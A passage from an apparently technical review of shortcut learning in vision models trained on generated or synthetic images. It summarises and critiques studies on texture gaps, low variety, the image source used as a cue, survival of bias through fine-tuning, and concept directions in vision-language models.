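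| VLC, fine-tuned on concepts | 86%, 68%, 53% | 100%, 91%, 84% | 100%, 99%, 97% |

Fine-tuning on answers produced near-perfect scores on two tasks with three objects, but with five objects the score on one of them fell close to chance. The model had learned something that worked for three objects and did not extend to five. VLC's scores fell much less. Fine-tuning on concepts carried over better to larger images, but it required a label for every object, which fine-tuning on answers did not have.

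An explicit reasoning step is not enough if it is unreliable. Chen and colleagues also tested Prism, which passes the vision-language model's list to a language model instead of a circuit. Prism recognised the digits about as well as VLC but added them less accurately, and it did no better than guessing on the odd-number task.

The circuit cannot correct errors in the list it receives. In the addition task, VLC's accuracy was almost identical to its concept accuracy, which apparently counts an image as correct only if every object in it is identified correctly. A misread digit nearly always changes the sum, so misreading one usually makes the answer wrong too.

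With the other two rules, the model can reach the right answer from wrong concepts. With seven bits, VLC without fine-tuning read every bit correctly in 49% of the images but gave the right answer in 60%, because two misread bits cancel out. With seven drawn objects, it recognised every object in 62% of the images and gave the right answer in 92%, so in about 30% it answered correctly from a list with at least one mistake. These are ordinary recognition errors, since VLC did not learn its concepts from the answers, but they go unnoticed for the same reason that reasoning shortcuts do, which is that many lists of concepts lead to the same label. If the recogniser in an ambulance mistook a pedestrian for a red light, the circuit would correctly apply the emergency rule and output "go".

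## Shortcuts that synthetic training images teach

Correct labels for every concept rule out reasoning shortcuts in the training data, but a detector can still connect a concept to the wrong cue in the pixels, such as "cube" to the colour red. Generated images add unintended cues that a network may learn, such as a texture that only the generator produces or a composition that the generator keeps repeating. The network may also learn to tell generated images from photographs and use that difference to guess the label.

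### Texture and fine detail

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* compares thirteen image generators from 2022 to 2025 as sources of training images. For each generator, the researchers made 500 images of each of 200 ImageNet classes, trained a classifier on them and tested it on photographs. A control classifier trained on the same number of photographs. To find out what was wrong with the generated images, the researchers repeated the comparison with transformed images:

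- A depth map records only how far away each point in the scene is, so it keeps shapes and removes colour and texture.
- A classifier called BagNet looks at separate patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which show texture but are too small to show the shape of an object.
- A low-pass filter keeps broad areas of light and dark, while a high-pass filter keeps fine detail such as fur or fabric.

If a transformation removes the faulty part of the generated images, the gap between them and photographs as training data should shrink. It did shrink with depth maps. The gap was much wider with small patches, and wider with fine detail than with broad areas. Prompts that described a whole scene improved the shapes but hardly helped the texture, so the texture faults probably come from the generators.

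Some of the damage happens in the last step of generation, when an autoencoder expands the generator's compressed image into pixels. The researchers compressed and expanded real photographs with the same autoencoders, trained classifiers on the results, and tested the classifiers on untouched photographs.

| Training photographs | All detail | Broad areas only | Fine detail only |
|---|---|---|---|
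| Untouched | 73.0% | 64.5% | 51.6% |
| Through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 70.5% | 63.1% | 37.6% |
| Through the autoencoder of Flux | 70.6% | 63.4% | 37.7% |

The autoencoder lowers accuracy by 14 points when a classifier is given only fine detail, but by only 2.5 points when it is given the whole image. Training on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave 45.5% accuracy, 27.5 points below training on photographs. The autoencoder accounts for less than a tenth of that gap, though other parts of the generator may distort texture further.

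Hennicke and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap Between Synthetic and Real*, found more direct evidence against texture as the main cause. They repainted all their training images in the style of various paintings, which replaces local texture but keeps the overall shapes. Accuracy fell from 87.8% to 75.6% for training on photographs and from 64.8% to 50.5% for training on generated images, so the gap grew slightly, from 23 to 25 points. Faulty texture therefore cannot be the whole explanation. This finding does not quite contradict the result with depth maps, because that classifier was also tested on depth maps, while the test photographs in this study apparently kept their textures.

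### Too little variety

Researchers running the first large experiments with text-to-image generators noticed that the images lacked variety. In *Fake it till you make it*, Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make "clones" of ImageNet, with one generated image for every photograph. Unlike the caption-based copies of cats and bears, these images matched the photographs only by class.

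The simplest prompt, the class name alone, caused several problems. "Papillon" produced butterflies, although the ImageNet class is a dog breed. "Pirate ship" tended to produce illustrations. Most generated images showed one large, centred object, whereas the photographs had more varied settings and often several objects.

Adding a dictionary definition to the prompt fixed the worst cases where the generator produced the wrong subject. To increase variety, the researchers lowered the guidance scale, which controls how strictly the generator follows the prompt. The table gives results for networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. "Renditions" are pictures such as paintings, cartoons and toys.

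| Training images | Photographs | Sketches | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 87.4% | 39.1% | 58.4% |
| Generated from class names, guidance 7.5 | 43.1% | 29.9% | 51.7% |
| Generated from class names, guidance 2 | 63.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| Generated from names and definitions, guidance 2 | 64.8% | 33.8% | 51.4% |
| The same, with 50 times as many images | 73.3% | 42.0% | 59.4% |

Lowering the guidance scale raised accuracy on photographs by 20 points, with the same generator and prompts. Individual images looked slightly worse at the lower setting, so the gain most likely came from greater variety among the images. Generating 50 times as many images added another 8.5 points but still left the network 14 points behind.

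#### Newer generators

Generators that make better-looking images have not solved this problem. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* trained classifiers on images made from class names alone, with a guidance scale of 2 for most generators. SDXL Turbo is a faster version of SDXL that makes an image in 4 steps instead of 50.

| Source of training images | Accuracy on new images from that source | Accuracy on photographs |
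|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| SDXL (2023) | 83.2% | 30.5% |
| SDXL Turbo (2023) | 99.2% | 10.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 92.6% | 39.4% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 93.3% | 24.7% |

The decline was uneven. Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than SDXL, but no later generator matched the one from 2022. The classifiers that did best on generated images often did badly on photographs. Networks trained to locate objects or trace their outlines showed the same trend.

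They measured variety by comparing generated images with photographs in CLIP's feature space. Coverage was the share of photographs with at least one generated image nearby. This estimates coverage in the theoretical sense, but it depends on which images CLIP places close together. Density measured how many generated images lay close to the photographs. Many of the poor sources had high density but low coverage, so their images clustered around a few typical photographs. SDXL was low on both, which suggests that its images lay away from the photographs altogether.

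Low variety in generated images can teach a shortcut because a simple rule is enough to separate the classes. Suppose that every generated goldfish is a large, centred orange shape against a blurred background, and no other class looks like that. A network can then recognise goldfish by the orange area in the middle, but it will miss a small goldfish in a plastic bag at a fair. The researchers observed that newer generators tend to centre the object in front of a plain or blurred background, but they did not test which cues the classifiers used. A rule like the goldfish one is therefore a plausible but untested explanation of the high scores on generated images.

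Detailed prompts increased coverage and accuracy, especially for the newer generators. These models can evidently produce more variety than they do from a class name alone. However, the researchers wrote the prompts by captioning the photographs they wanted to replace, which a developer without photographs cannot do.

An experiment by Hennicke and colleagues suggests how much the content of training images matters. Training on Stable Diffusion 2.1 images generated from text gave an accuracy of only 40.3%. Accuracy rose to 66.6% with a version of the generator that takes a photograph's CLIP embedding as its prompt. The embedding carries more information than any written prompt could, possibly including some about appearance, so content may not account for the whole 26-point gain.

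#### Where the clones did better than photographs

In the 100-class experiment, models trained on the clones were more accurate on sketches and renditions than models trained on real images, probably because some of the generated images were drawings. When definitions made the images more photographic, accuracy fell from 41.8% to 33.8% on sketches and from 64.2% to 51.4% on renditions, but rose slightly on photographs.

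The advantage disappeared with all 1,000 classes. A network trained on the best clone reached 42.9% accuracy on photographs, compared with 76% to 80% for networks trained on ImageNet itself. It also did worse on sketches and renditions.

The result was different when Sariyildiz and colleagues reused the networks for new tasks. They kept each network's learned features and trained a new linear layer on photographs of, for example, aircraft, flowers or food. Averaged over ten such tasks, the features from the 1,000-class clone reached 68.4%, compared with 65.7% to 66.5% for features learned from real ImageNet photographs. Most of what the network had learned from generated images was therefore useful for photographs, even though its original answers were often wrong.

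To locate the problem more precisely, Hennicke and colleagues divided a network into 18 layers, trained the earlier layers on one kind of image, froze them and trained the rest on the other kind. When the first 16 layers were trained on generated images and the last two on photographs, accuracy was only 3.5 points lower than when all 18 were trained on photographs. Training the seventeenth layer on generated images as well lowered accuracy by another 11.3 points.

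Early layers respond to edges and simple patterns, and later ones combine them into features specific to a class. If faulty texture were the main problem, we might expect more damage in the early layers. The result fits better with shortcut learning, in which the network detects useful features but learns the wrong combinations of them. It also suggests that the network can be repaired by retraining its last layers on fewer photographs than full training requires. When the last two layers were retrained on an eighth of the photographs, accuracy was 7 points below that of full training on photographs, compared with 20 points below for a network trained from scratch on the same eighth.

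### The image source as a cue

Developers often use generated images to fill gaps in a set of photographs. Suppose a set contains 900 photographs of dogs indoors and 100 of dogs outdoors, along with 100 of cats indoors and 900 of cats outdoors. A network can classify 90% of these photographs correctly using only the background. To prevent this, a developer adds 800 generated images of dogs outdoors and 800 of cats indoors.

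| | Dogs | Cats | Share of dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, indoors | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Photographs, outdoors | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Generated, indoors | 0 | 800 | 0% |
| Generated, outdoors | 800 | 0 | 100% |
| All images, indoors | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| All images, outdoors | 900 | 900 | 50% |

The totals are balanced, so the background alone no longer predicts the animal. But every generated outdoor image shows a dog, while 90% of the outdoor photographs still show cats. A network that recognises both the background and the source of an image can label indoor photographs and generated outdoor images "dog" and the rest "cat". This rule correctly labels 3,400 of the 3,600 training images (94%) without using the animal. On photographs, it is the same as the old background rule, so it mislabels every outdoor dog and every indoor cat.

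The rule requires a network that can tell generated images from photographs. Current networks do this easily, as when they separated the cats and bears from their copies almost perfectly.

#### Digits and heart scans

*Synthetic Simplicity* (Raja Babu, Sathish and colleagues, 2024) tested whether networks use an image's source, real or generated, as a shortcut. The paper's concern was medical imaging, where developers may generate extra images of a rare condition because they have few real ones. Most images of that condition are then generated, while most images of healthy patients are real.

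In the main experiment, a network had to distinguish two-chamber from four-chamber views of the heart in ultrasound scans. In the extreme case, all the two-chamber training images were real and all the four-chamber ones were generated. The network did well on test images that followed this pattern, but its accuracy was close to zero on generated two-chamber images and real four-chamber images, because it had learned to tell real images from generated ones instead of telling the two views apart. A second network, trained to distinguish handwritten 2s from 4s, behaved in much the same way.

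The researchers also varied the share of generated images in each class. When it was about half in every class, an image's source no longer predicted its label, and accuracy was similar for all four combinations of source and label.

As the mixture became more one-sided, accuracy dropped more abruptly for the heart scans than for the digits. Raja Babu and colleagues suggest that a harder task makes a network more likely to rely on the easier cue. That is reasonable, but the heart network had 400 training images per class, compared with 6,000 for the digit network. The experiments also used different networks and image generators, and neither used ordinary photographs.

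#### Generated images first, photographs second

Balancing the sources within each class would not be enough for the cats and dogs, because the network can combine source with background. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) proves that adding generated images can never remove this combined cue from a biased set of photographs. This is because dogs still make up 90% of the indoor photographs and 10% of the outdoor ones, whatever the developer adds. The theorem concerns the training set and does not establish whether a network will use the cue. It also assumes that the developer keeps all the photographs with equal weight.

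Their solution is to train in two stages:

1. The network trains on generated images alone, with the same number for every combination of class and background. The background predicts nothing, and neither does the source, because all the images have the same one.
2. The network then trains on the photographs alone. The source is again the same for all of them, but the background still predicts the class, so the network can relearn that shortcut. Methods that give more weight to rare combinations can reduce this risk.

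The researchers tested the method on three datasets, using images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. In CelebA-HQ, the network had to decide whether a person was smiling when most smiling people in the training set had the same gender. In UTK-Face, it had to recognise a person's gender when gender was linked to age. SpuCo Animals contains small dogs mostly indoors, large dogs mostly outdoors, and land birds and water birds in their usual surroundings. The misleading link held for 90% to 99.9% of each class, depending on the experiment.

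Their main measure was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst. This is usually a subgroup in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as large dogs indoors. The two-stage method improved it by up to 20% over earlier ways of adding generated images. The results for SpuCo Animals, averaged over several strengths of the link, show how much the order matters:

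| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Average of all groups |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 30.6% | 68.1% |
| Generated images only | 51.2% | 77.0% |
| Both together, with a balanced generated set | 48.9% | 76.8% |
| Both together, with generated images filling the gaps | 59.5% | 75.6% |
| Photographs first, then generated images | 59.6% | 82.8% |
| Generated images first, then photographs | 72.6% | 83.4% |

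Qraitem and colleagues attribute the gain to separating the two sources during training. But training on photographs first also separates them, and it gave no better worst-group accuracy than the best mixture. Ending with photographs seems just as important, probably because it adapts the network to their appearance.

Part of the gain comes from the extra training images. On CelebA-HQ, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without generated images and 82.3% with the two-stage method. It was still 69.6% when the generated images had the same gender bias as the photographs, so almost half the improvement did not depend on balance. Accuracy was also lower, at 77.6%, when the prompts did not specify a gender, probably because Stable Diffusion does not produce men and women equally often for each expression.

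#### When mixing helps

Training on a mix of photographs and generated images does not always do harm. *SAGE* (2026) describes a method that trains a network on both together and then retrains only its final layer on a separate set of images. The researchers compared this network with one trained on photographs alone, retraining the final layer of each on the same real images. Mixing raised worst-group accuracy by 18.5 points on CelebA and 7.9 on MetaShift. The 0.6-point gain on Waterbirds was within the variation between runs.

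This is compatible with the theorem. A network trained on a mixture may learn good features but a final rule that depends on the source. That rule does not help reduce the loss when the final layer is retrained on real images alone. Qraitem and colleagues found something similar when they combined the balanced mixture with methods that correct for both background and source. Worst-group accuracy on the mixture, averaged over the three datasets, rose from 52.6% to 69.0%, close to the 70.3% of two-stage training without any correction.

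### The order of learning

Starting with balanced images has an advantage, so early training may determine which cue a network prefers. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies this with drawn images that combine one of four shapes with one of four textures. The network has to name the shape, and "cue precision" means how reliably the texture predicts the label.

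A small network trained from the start on images whose texture reliably indicated their shape scored 89.4% when texture and shape matched as in training, but 5.6% when they conflicted. Guessing would score 25%. The network did worse than that because it usually named the shape that had gone with the texture in training. A network that first saw random textures scored 87.7% on matching images and 81.2% on conflicting ones.

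Degrading the images worked less well than using random textures, because a degraded texture can still predict the label perfectly, and the network learned to use it. Adding blur or noise to renderings is therefore unlikely to remove a shortcut if the misleading cue remains recognisable.

#### Does this also happen with photographs?

Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They created the shortcut by laying an artificial texture over each photograph and varying how often the texture matched the class.

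In one version, they took several existing vision networks, left their features unchanged and trained only a new classifier on top. The table gives average accuracies.

| Texture matches the class in training | Test: matching texture | Test: conflicting texture | Test: texture removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of images (chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% | 65.9% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 11.4% | 35.6% |
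| 100%, degraded images | 83.6% | 5.6% | 12.9% |

The last column shows that a shortcut can lower accuracy even when no misleading cue is present. A classifier that relied on the texture was much less accurate when the texture was removed. But most of this drop appeared only when the texture was a perfect predictor in training. When a quarter of the training images were exceptions, accuracy without the texture fell by just 3 points.

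This version concerns the strength of the cue, so the researchers tested the order of training separately by training two networks from scratch. The networks scored 30.5% on photographs with conflicting textures after a first phase in which textures matched only as often as chance, and 8.8% after a first phase with 75% matches. Early training had an effect in the same direction as on the drawings, but one further pass through images with a highly predictive texture reduced the 30.5% to 4.7%. The benefit of a good start therefore did not last on photographs, as it clearly had for the drawn shapes.

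### Photographs teach shortcuts too

A network trained only on photographs also learns shortcuts, and some of them involve the kind of fine detail that generators get wrong. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, looked for these shortcuts in an image's frequencies, the wave patterns of different direction and fineness that add up to the image. A repeated texture, such as a zebra's stripes, may depend on only a few frequencies.

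For each ImageNet class, the researchers searched for a small set of frequencies from which a network could still recognise the class. They tried many random sets and kept the best. They then searched within those, keeping 60% of the frequencies in each of six rounds, which left about 5%. The table shows the number of classes, out of 1,000, for which these frequencies were enough to recognise more than a given share of the test images.

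| Network | More than 10% recognised | More than 50% recognised | More than 90% recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 classes | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 3 |

Weak frequency shortcuts are therefore common, and very strong ones are rare. The search may have missed some shortcuts because it tested only a sample of the possible frequency sets. But a network that can recognise a class from a few frequencies may not rely on them when it sees the whole image.

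The most extreme case is "window screen". ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the ordinary photographs in this class, but 94% when they contained only the selected frequencies. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on these frequencies. But removing 95% of the frequencies can leave a pattern of lines on a picture, and the network might call almost any such picture a window screen. The reported rates cannot rule this out because they count only pictures that belong to the class.

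The harm these shortcuts do depends on the test images. The networks did better on classes with frequency shortcuts than on other classes when the test images were ordinary photographs or photographs with noise, blur or fog. This may be partly because easy classes are more likely to pass the threshold. The networks did worse on the shortcut classes when the test images were renditions such as cartoons and paintings, where the usual textures are missing or different.

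A network trained on photographs learns textures that happen to accompany each class in camera images, so its advantage when tested on photographs does not come entirely from learning the concepts better. A network trained on generated images has less opportunity to learn these textures because generators reproduce fine detail poorly. Its lower accuracy on photographs may therefore come partly from lacking this photographic shortcut, as well as from relying on synthetic ones.

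## Whether shortcuts carry over to photographs

A model that learned a shortcut from synthetic images may keep using it on photographs, or the cue may stop working when the image type changes. Overall accuracy on photographs does not show which has happened, because a model that no longer recognises the concept also scores badly.

### Photographs that agree or conflict with the cue

Suppose a model learned to tell cubes from balls using renderings in which every cube was red and every ball was blue. In photographs of toys, red cubes and blue balls fit this pattern, while blue cubes and red balls break it. Comparing the model's accuracy on these two groups shows whether colour still affects its answers.

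| Accuracy where colour agrees | Accuracy where colour conflicts | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | The shortcut still acts |
| 60% | 60% | Colour has lost its effect, but the model recognises shape poorly |
| 90% | 90% | The model recognises shape and ignores colour |

Blue cubes may be harder for any model to recognise than red ones, for example because their edges stand out less, and this could explain part of a gap. Researchers can check this with a control model trained on renderings with random colours. If the control scores 85% on the agreeing photographs and 75% on the conflicting ones, difficulty accounts for about 10 of the 40 points in the first row, and the shortcut for about 30.

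Equal scores do not prove that the shortcut is gone. For example, if yellowish lamplight makes the colours hard to recognise, a colour rule fails about equally often in both groups. The same model may follow that rule again in daylight.

The comparison also requires a cue that occurs in photographs. Faint artefacts from the image generator do not occur in photographs, so they cannot point to the wrong label there. A model that relied on them loses its cue, and its accuracy falls on all photographs.

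### What fine-tuning removes

Developers often fine-tune a model on photographs for their own task, which may remove an earlier shortcut. Two studies from 2022 and 2023 examined whether it does, using image classifiers that are small by current standards. Both used photographs for the original training as well as the fine-tuning, so they don't show how a change from synthetic images to photographs affects a shortcut.

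#### Shortcuts that survive

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, planted a cue in ImageNet by adding a yellow square to some dog photographs. They trained a network on the altered dataset and adapted it to other datasets that didn't contain the squares. Then they added the square to test photographs and measured how many correct answers became wrong. As a control, they repeated the test with a network trained on the unaltered ImageNet and adapted in the same way.

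When the researchers retrained only the last layer, the square misled the network far more often than the control did on a range of new tasks. Retraining all layers weakened the effect but did not remove it. The main experiments used a ResNet-18, and the square affected other architectures less when all their layers were retrained. The number of dog photographs that had carried the square made no clear difference.

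Salman and colleagues explain why a shortcut can survive using a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of its input values. Training on an image x with label y changes the weights w by a multiple of

(σ(w·x) − y) · x

where σ converts the score w·x into a probability. Suppose one input value is 1 if the image contains a yellow square and 0 otherwise. In fine-tuning photographs without squares, this value is always 0, so its weight never changes. The old weight takes effect again as soon as a square appears.

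One remedy is to add the square to fine-tuning photographs at random, so that it no longer predicts anything. This removed the shortcut when the researchers retrained all layers, but only partly when they retrained just the last one.

Cues that occur naturally in photographs also survived fine-tuning. In one experiment, a network learned to tell dogs from cats using MS-COCO photographs in which people appeared with dogs but never with cats. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 485 photographs of each animal, none of which showed people. The presence of a person still strongly affected its answers, even when all its layers were fine-tuned.

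In another experiment, the network classified faces as young or old. Its first training set had four times as many old men as young men, and four times as many young women as old women. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of young and old women, it still tended to classify men as old. Adding men to the fine-tuning set did not eliminate this tendency. The main text describes the expanded set as half women, but the appendix gives 80%, so the result is weaker evidence against balancing than it first appears.

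Even networks pretrained on the unaltered ImageNet shifted towards particular answers when the researchers laid a chain-link pattern or a yellow disc over CIFAR-10 photographs, although CIFAR-10 has no class for fences or tennis balls. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone did not shift in this way.

#### Fine-tuning images that correct the shortcut

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that fine-tuning on the right images can undo much of a network's bias from pretraining. They always retrained all layers. In their first experiment, they trained a network to tell men from women in the portrait collection CelebA, so that its features strongly reflected gender. They then fine-tuned it on 1,024 portraits to recognise another attribute, such as earrings, and compared it with networks first trained to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces.

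Bias here means the difference between women and men in the rate of false alarms, where the network reports an attribute that is absent. The gender-trained network was more biased than the others on four of eleven attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. Fine-tuning on more images removed the difference, with about 512 portraits needed for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes, which are harder to spot and more closely linked to gender in the data.

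Changing the mix of fine-tuning images also helped. The table gives results for bags under the eyes, using a network pretrained with MoCo, a method that needs no labels. In the test set, only 20% of the people with bags under their eyes were women. AUC is the probability that the network scores a random person with the attribute higher than a random person without it.

| Share of women among fine-tuning portraits with the attribute | AUC | False-alarm rate for women minus rate for men |
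|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

Raising the share from 20% to 40% almost removed the difference, with little loss of accuracy. Developers who cannot collect new portraits can give more weight to some of the existing ones, but this was less effective, reducing the difference from −0.45 to −0.17 for the same change in share. In MS-COCO photographs, the same change for chairs reduced a much smaller difference, from −0.024 to −0.002, with no loss of AUC.

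These figures do not show how much of the bias came from pretraining. Even without pretraining, a network would learn to link the attribute with gender from a fine-tuning set of portraits in which only 20% of the people with the attribute are women.

#### How the results fit together

Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze most of the layers. Freezing the layers explains why random yellow squares failed to remove the shortcut when only the last layer was retrained, but not why the shortcut remained in the dog and cat case after the whole network was retrained. The fine-tuning photographs of dogs and cats contained no people, so they did not train the network to respond to people differently.

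Fine-tuning therefore seems to work best when the network's features can change and the new images include cases where the cue conflicts with the label. If the same holds after training on renderings, photographs of blue cubes and red balls should correct a colour rule, but photographs that repeat the original colours would not. A network that had relied on generator artefacts might still respond to them, but this would matter only if it were later used on generated images. *From Fake to Real* tries to prevent shortcut learning by training the network on balanced generated images before photographs.

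### Generated images with misleading cues

A direct test would plant a cue in synthetic training images, then compare accuracy on photographs where the cue points to the correct class with accuracy on photographs where it points to a wrong one. Salman and colleagues planted their cues in photographs rather than synthetic images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* comes closer, because it trained models on generated images with misleading cues and tested them on photographs. However, the cues already misled the models before this training.

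The researchers started with 11,225 questions about photographs that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o and human reviewers narrowed these down to 194 errors that a misleading cue could explain. For example, an umbrella can make a model answer that it is raining when the scene is sunny. For each error, the researchers used Stable Diffusion to make ten images with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

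All 15 models the researchers tested did worse on the original photographs than on the generated images with the same cue. OpenAI's o3, for instance, scored 29% on the photographs and 50% on the generated images, where guessing would give 41%. The researchers had selected the photographs because GPT-4o failed on them, and they note that the generated scenes are less complex, so the difference does not show that the cues act more strongly in photographs.

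They then fine-tuned two open models and tested them on photographs with cues absent from the fine-tuning set. "Ordinary questions" are random questions from the same sources.

| Fine-tuned on | Misleading photographs, Llama 3.2 11B | Misleading photographs, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Ordinary questions, Llama 3.2 11B | Ordinary questions, Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
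| Misleading photographs | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with misleading cues | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| The same generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

Training on generated images clearly changed how the models answered questions about photographs. It had a larger effect than training on misleading photographs, perhaps because there were ten times as many generated images. Each test set contained only about 25 photographs, but the gains of about 40 points are too large to come from a few lucky answers.

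The researchers conclude that the models learned to ignore misleading cues in general, and that they lost accuracy on ordinary questions because they had relied on such cues there. The models may instead have learned a new shortcut. In every generated training image, the most obvious cue pointed to a wrong answer, so a model could do well by rejecting the answer that seemed most likely at first. This rule would also work on misleading photographs and fail on ordinary ones, which matches the results in the table.

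If the second explanation is right, a shortcut carried over from generated images to photographs. Training a model on generated images both with and without the cue could help decide between the two explanations. If that model kept its gain on misleading photographs and did no worse on ordinary questions, it would probably have learned to look more carefully at the scene.

Training on drawings can also make a model rely less on prior expectations. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), researchers trained two Qwen2.5-VL models to count legs on simple drawings of birds and four-legged animals. They then tested the models on VLMBias, a set of pictures altered so that the usual answer is wrong, for example by giving an animal an extra leg. Both models scored 0% on the animal questions before training and between 22% and 35% afterwards. Gains on questions about other objects were smaller and less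 consistent, so the models had not learned to check the picture in general. The result is also weak evidence about ordinary photographs, because the test pictures show impossible animals.

### Colour directions learned from drawings

We can also examine a model's internal activations to see whether it represents a concept the same way in drawings and photographs. A concept direction is a vector in these activations that stands for a concept, such as "red". If a direction learned from drawings also controls the model's output for photographs, the model uses at least part of the same representation for both.

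Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, tested this with six colours and three open vision-language models. The researchers extracted colour directions from the models' image vectors in three ways:

- For a plain probe, they trained a small classifier to detect whether a drawing with many shapes contained a given colour. The direction that the classifier used became the colour direction.
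- For a restricted probe, they compared probes for all 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes, and found the ten directions that captured most of the variation. They kept only the part of each probe direction that lay within these ten.
- For a class average, they averaged the vectors for a colour across drawings of a single shape, then subtracted the average for all the drawings.

To change red to blue, they altered every image vector h using the directions v for the two colours:

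h′ = h − (h·v_red) v_red + (h·v_red) v_blue

If h has a component of 3 in the direction for red, this replaces it with a component of 3 in the direction for blue. The photograph and the question stay the same. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL described a red rose as blue, and its description was otherwise fluent and on topic.

The main test used 60 photographs, ten for each colour, and 300 interventions, ten for each ordered pair of colours. The researchers intervened only when the model had named the original colour correctly. An intervention succeeded if the model then named the new colour.

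| Source of the colour direction | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Restricted probe | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Class average | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

The class averages worked well on the photographs in all three models, although the drawings used one fixed shade per colour and the photographs had varied shades and lighting. The plain probes mostly failed on the photographs, even though they had classified the colours in new drawings with at least 99.6% accuracy.

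Savietto and colleagues attribute this failure to shortcuts in the probes. Suppose red shapes raise two internal values, and the language model uses only one of them to name colours. A probe can detect red perfectly from the other value, but changing that value does not affect the model's answer. Good accuracy on synthetic images therefore does not show that a probe has found the representation the model uses.

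The probes also performed badly on drawings, so the move to photographs may not explain their failure. In another experiment, the researchers tried to make the models treat one coloured shape in a drawing as another, for example a red square as a blue triangle, without affecting a third shape. This task was harder, and the plain probes succeeded in 0% to 2% of cases, compared with 36% to 78% for the class averages. The interventions also do not measure whether a probe can still detect red in a photograph, which it might do very well.

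The plain probes and the class averages differed in their source drawings as well as their method of extraction, since the probes learned from drawings with many shapes and the averages came from drawings with one. The restricted probes are a fairer comparison because they started from the same kind of training as the plain probes. They improved on the plain probes in all three models, which suggests that the plain probes did contain irrelevant parts.

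The success of the class averages makes it more plausible that a colour shortcut could carry over to photographs. Suppose a model learned from drawings that red objects are cubes, and it detects red using a direction that also responds to red objects in photographs. Switching to photographs alone would not disable this rule. However, Savietto and colleagues did not train a model on such a link, so their experiment shows that the colour cue can carry over but does not test whether a rule based on it does.

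#### Shape

The researchers ran a smaller experiment on shape with 297 MS-COCO photographs. Each came with a question that began "What shape is", and the answer was square, circle, triangle, heart, star or pentagon. The models answered between 111 and 183 of the questions correctly, and the researchers tried to change the answers to each of the other shapes.

| Source of the shape direction | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
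|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probe | 0.3% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Restricted probe | 9.3% | 22% | 0.9% |
| Class average | 19.7% | 1.1% | 25.8% |

Savietto and colleagues think that shape transfers less well than colour because it depends more on context. Colour is a surface property that looks broadly similar in drawings and photographs. Shapes can be drawn on their own, but in photographs they are the shapes of objects, such as the round pool and triangular road sign in their examples. A direction learned from isolated, uniform shapes may miss how the model represents such objects. The photographs in Bongard-RWR pose a similar problem, since a solver has to recognise a slice of pizza as a triangle.

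The results for individual shapes are consistent with this explanation. In Qwen2.5-VL, interventions using class averages succeeded in changing the answer 86% of the time for stars and 68% for hearts, but only 1% for both squares and circles. Stars and hearts in photographs are often printed symbols or decorations that look much like drawings, whereas squares and circles are more often signs, plates or clocks. A model may also have learned to associate clocks with roundness, and so answer "circle" regardless of changes to the direction for "circle". The researchers did not test these possibilities separately. Squares and circles made up 201 of the 297 photographs, which helps explain the low average success rates.

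Colour sometimes transfers worse than shape. When a detector moved from plain to textured CLEVR scenes, it lost most of its accuracy on colour but kept most of it on shape. Patterned surfaces obscure an object's colour, whereas Savietto and colleagues chose photographs of objects with one main colour.

If the difference also holds for trained classifiers, a move to photographs could weaken the intended rule more than the shortcut in the model that learned from red cubes and blue balls. That model's shortcut depends on colour, while the intended rule depends on shape.

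### Replacing photographed examples with generated ones

Concept directions are also used to explain image classifiers. If moving a zebra photograph's activations along the "striped" direction raises the classifier's "zebra" score, stripes appear to affect its answer. Finding enough photographs of every concept takes time, so *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generated images could replace them.

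The researchers collected 3,860 photographs of 41 concepts, including textures ("striped"), materials ("metal") and objects ("steeple"). Three image generators each made 200 pictures of every concept. The researchers then used four image classifiers to compute one direction from the photographs and one from each generator's pictures.

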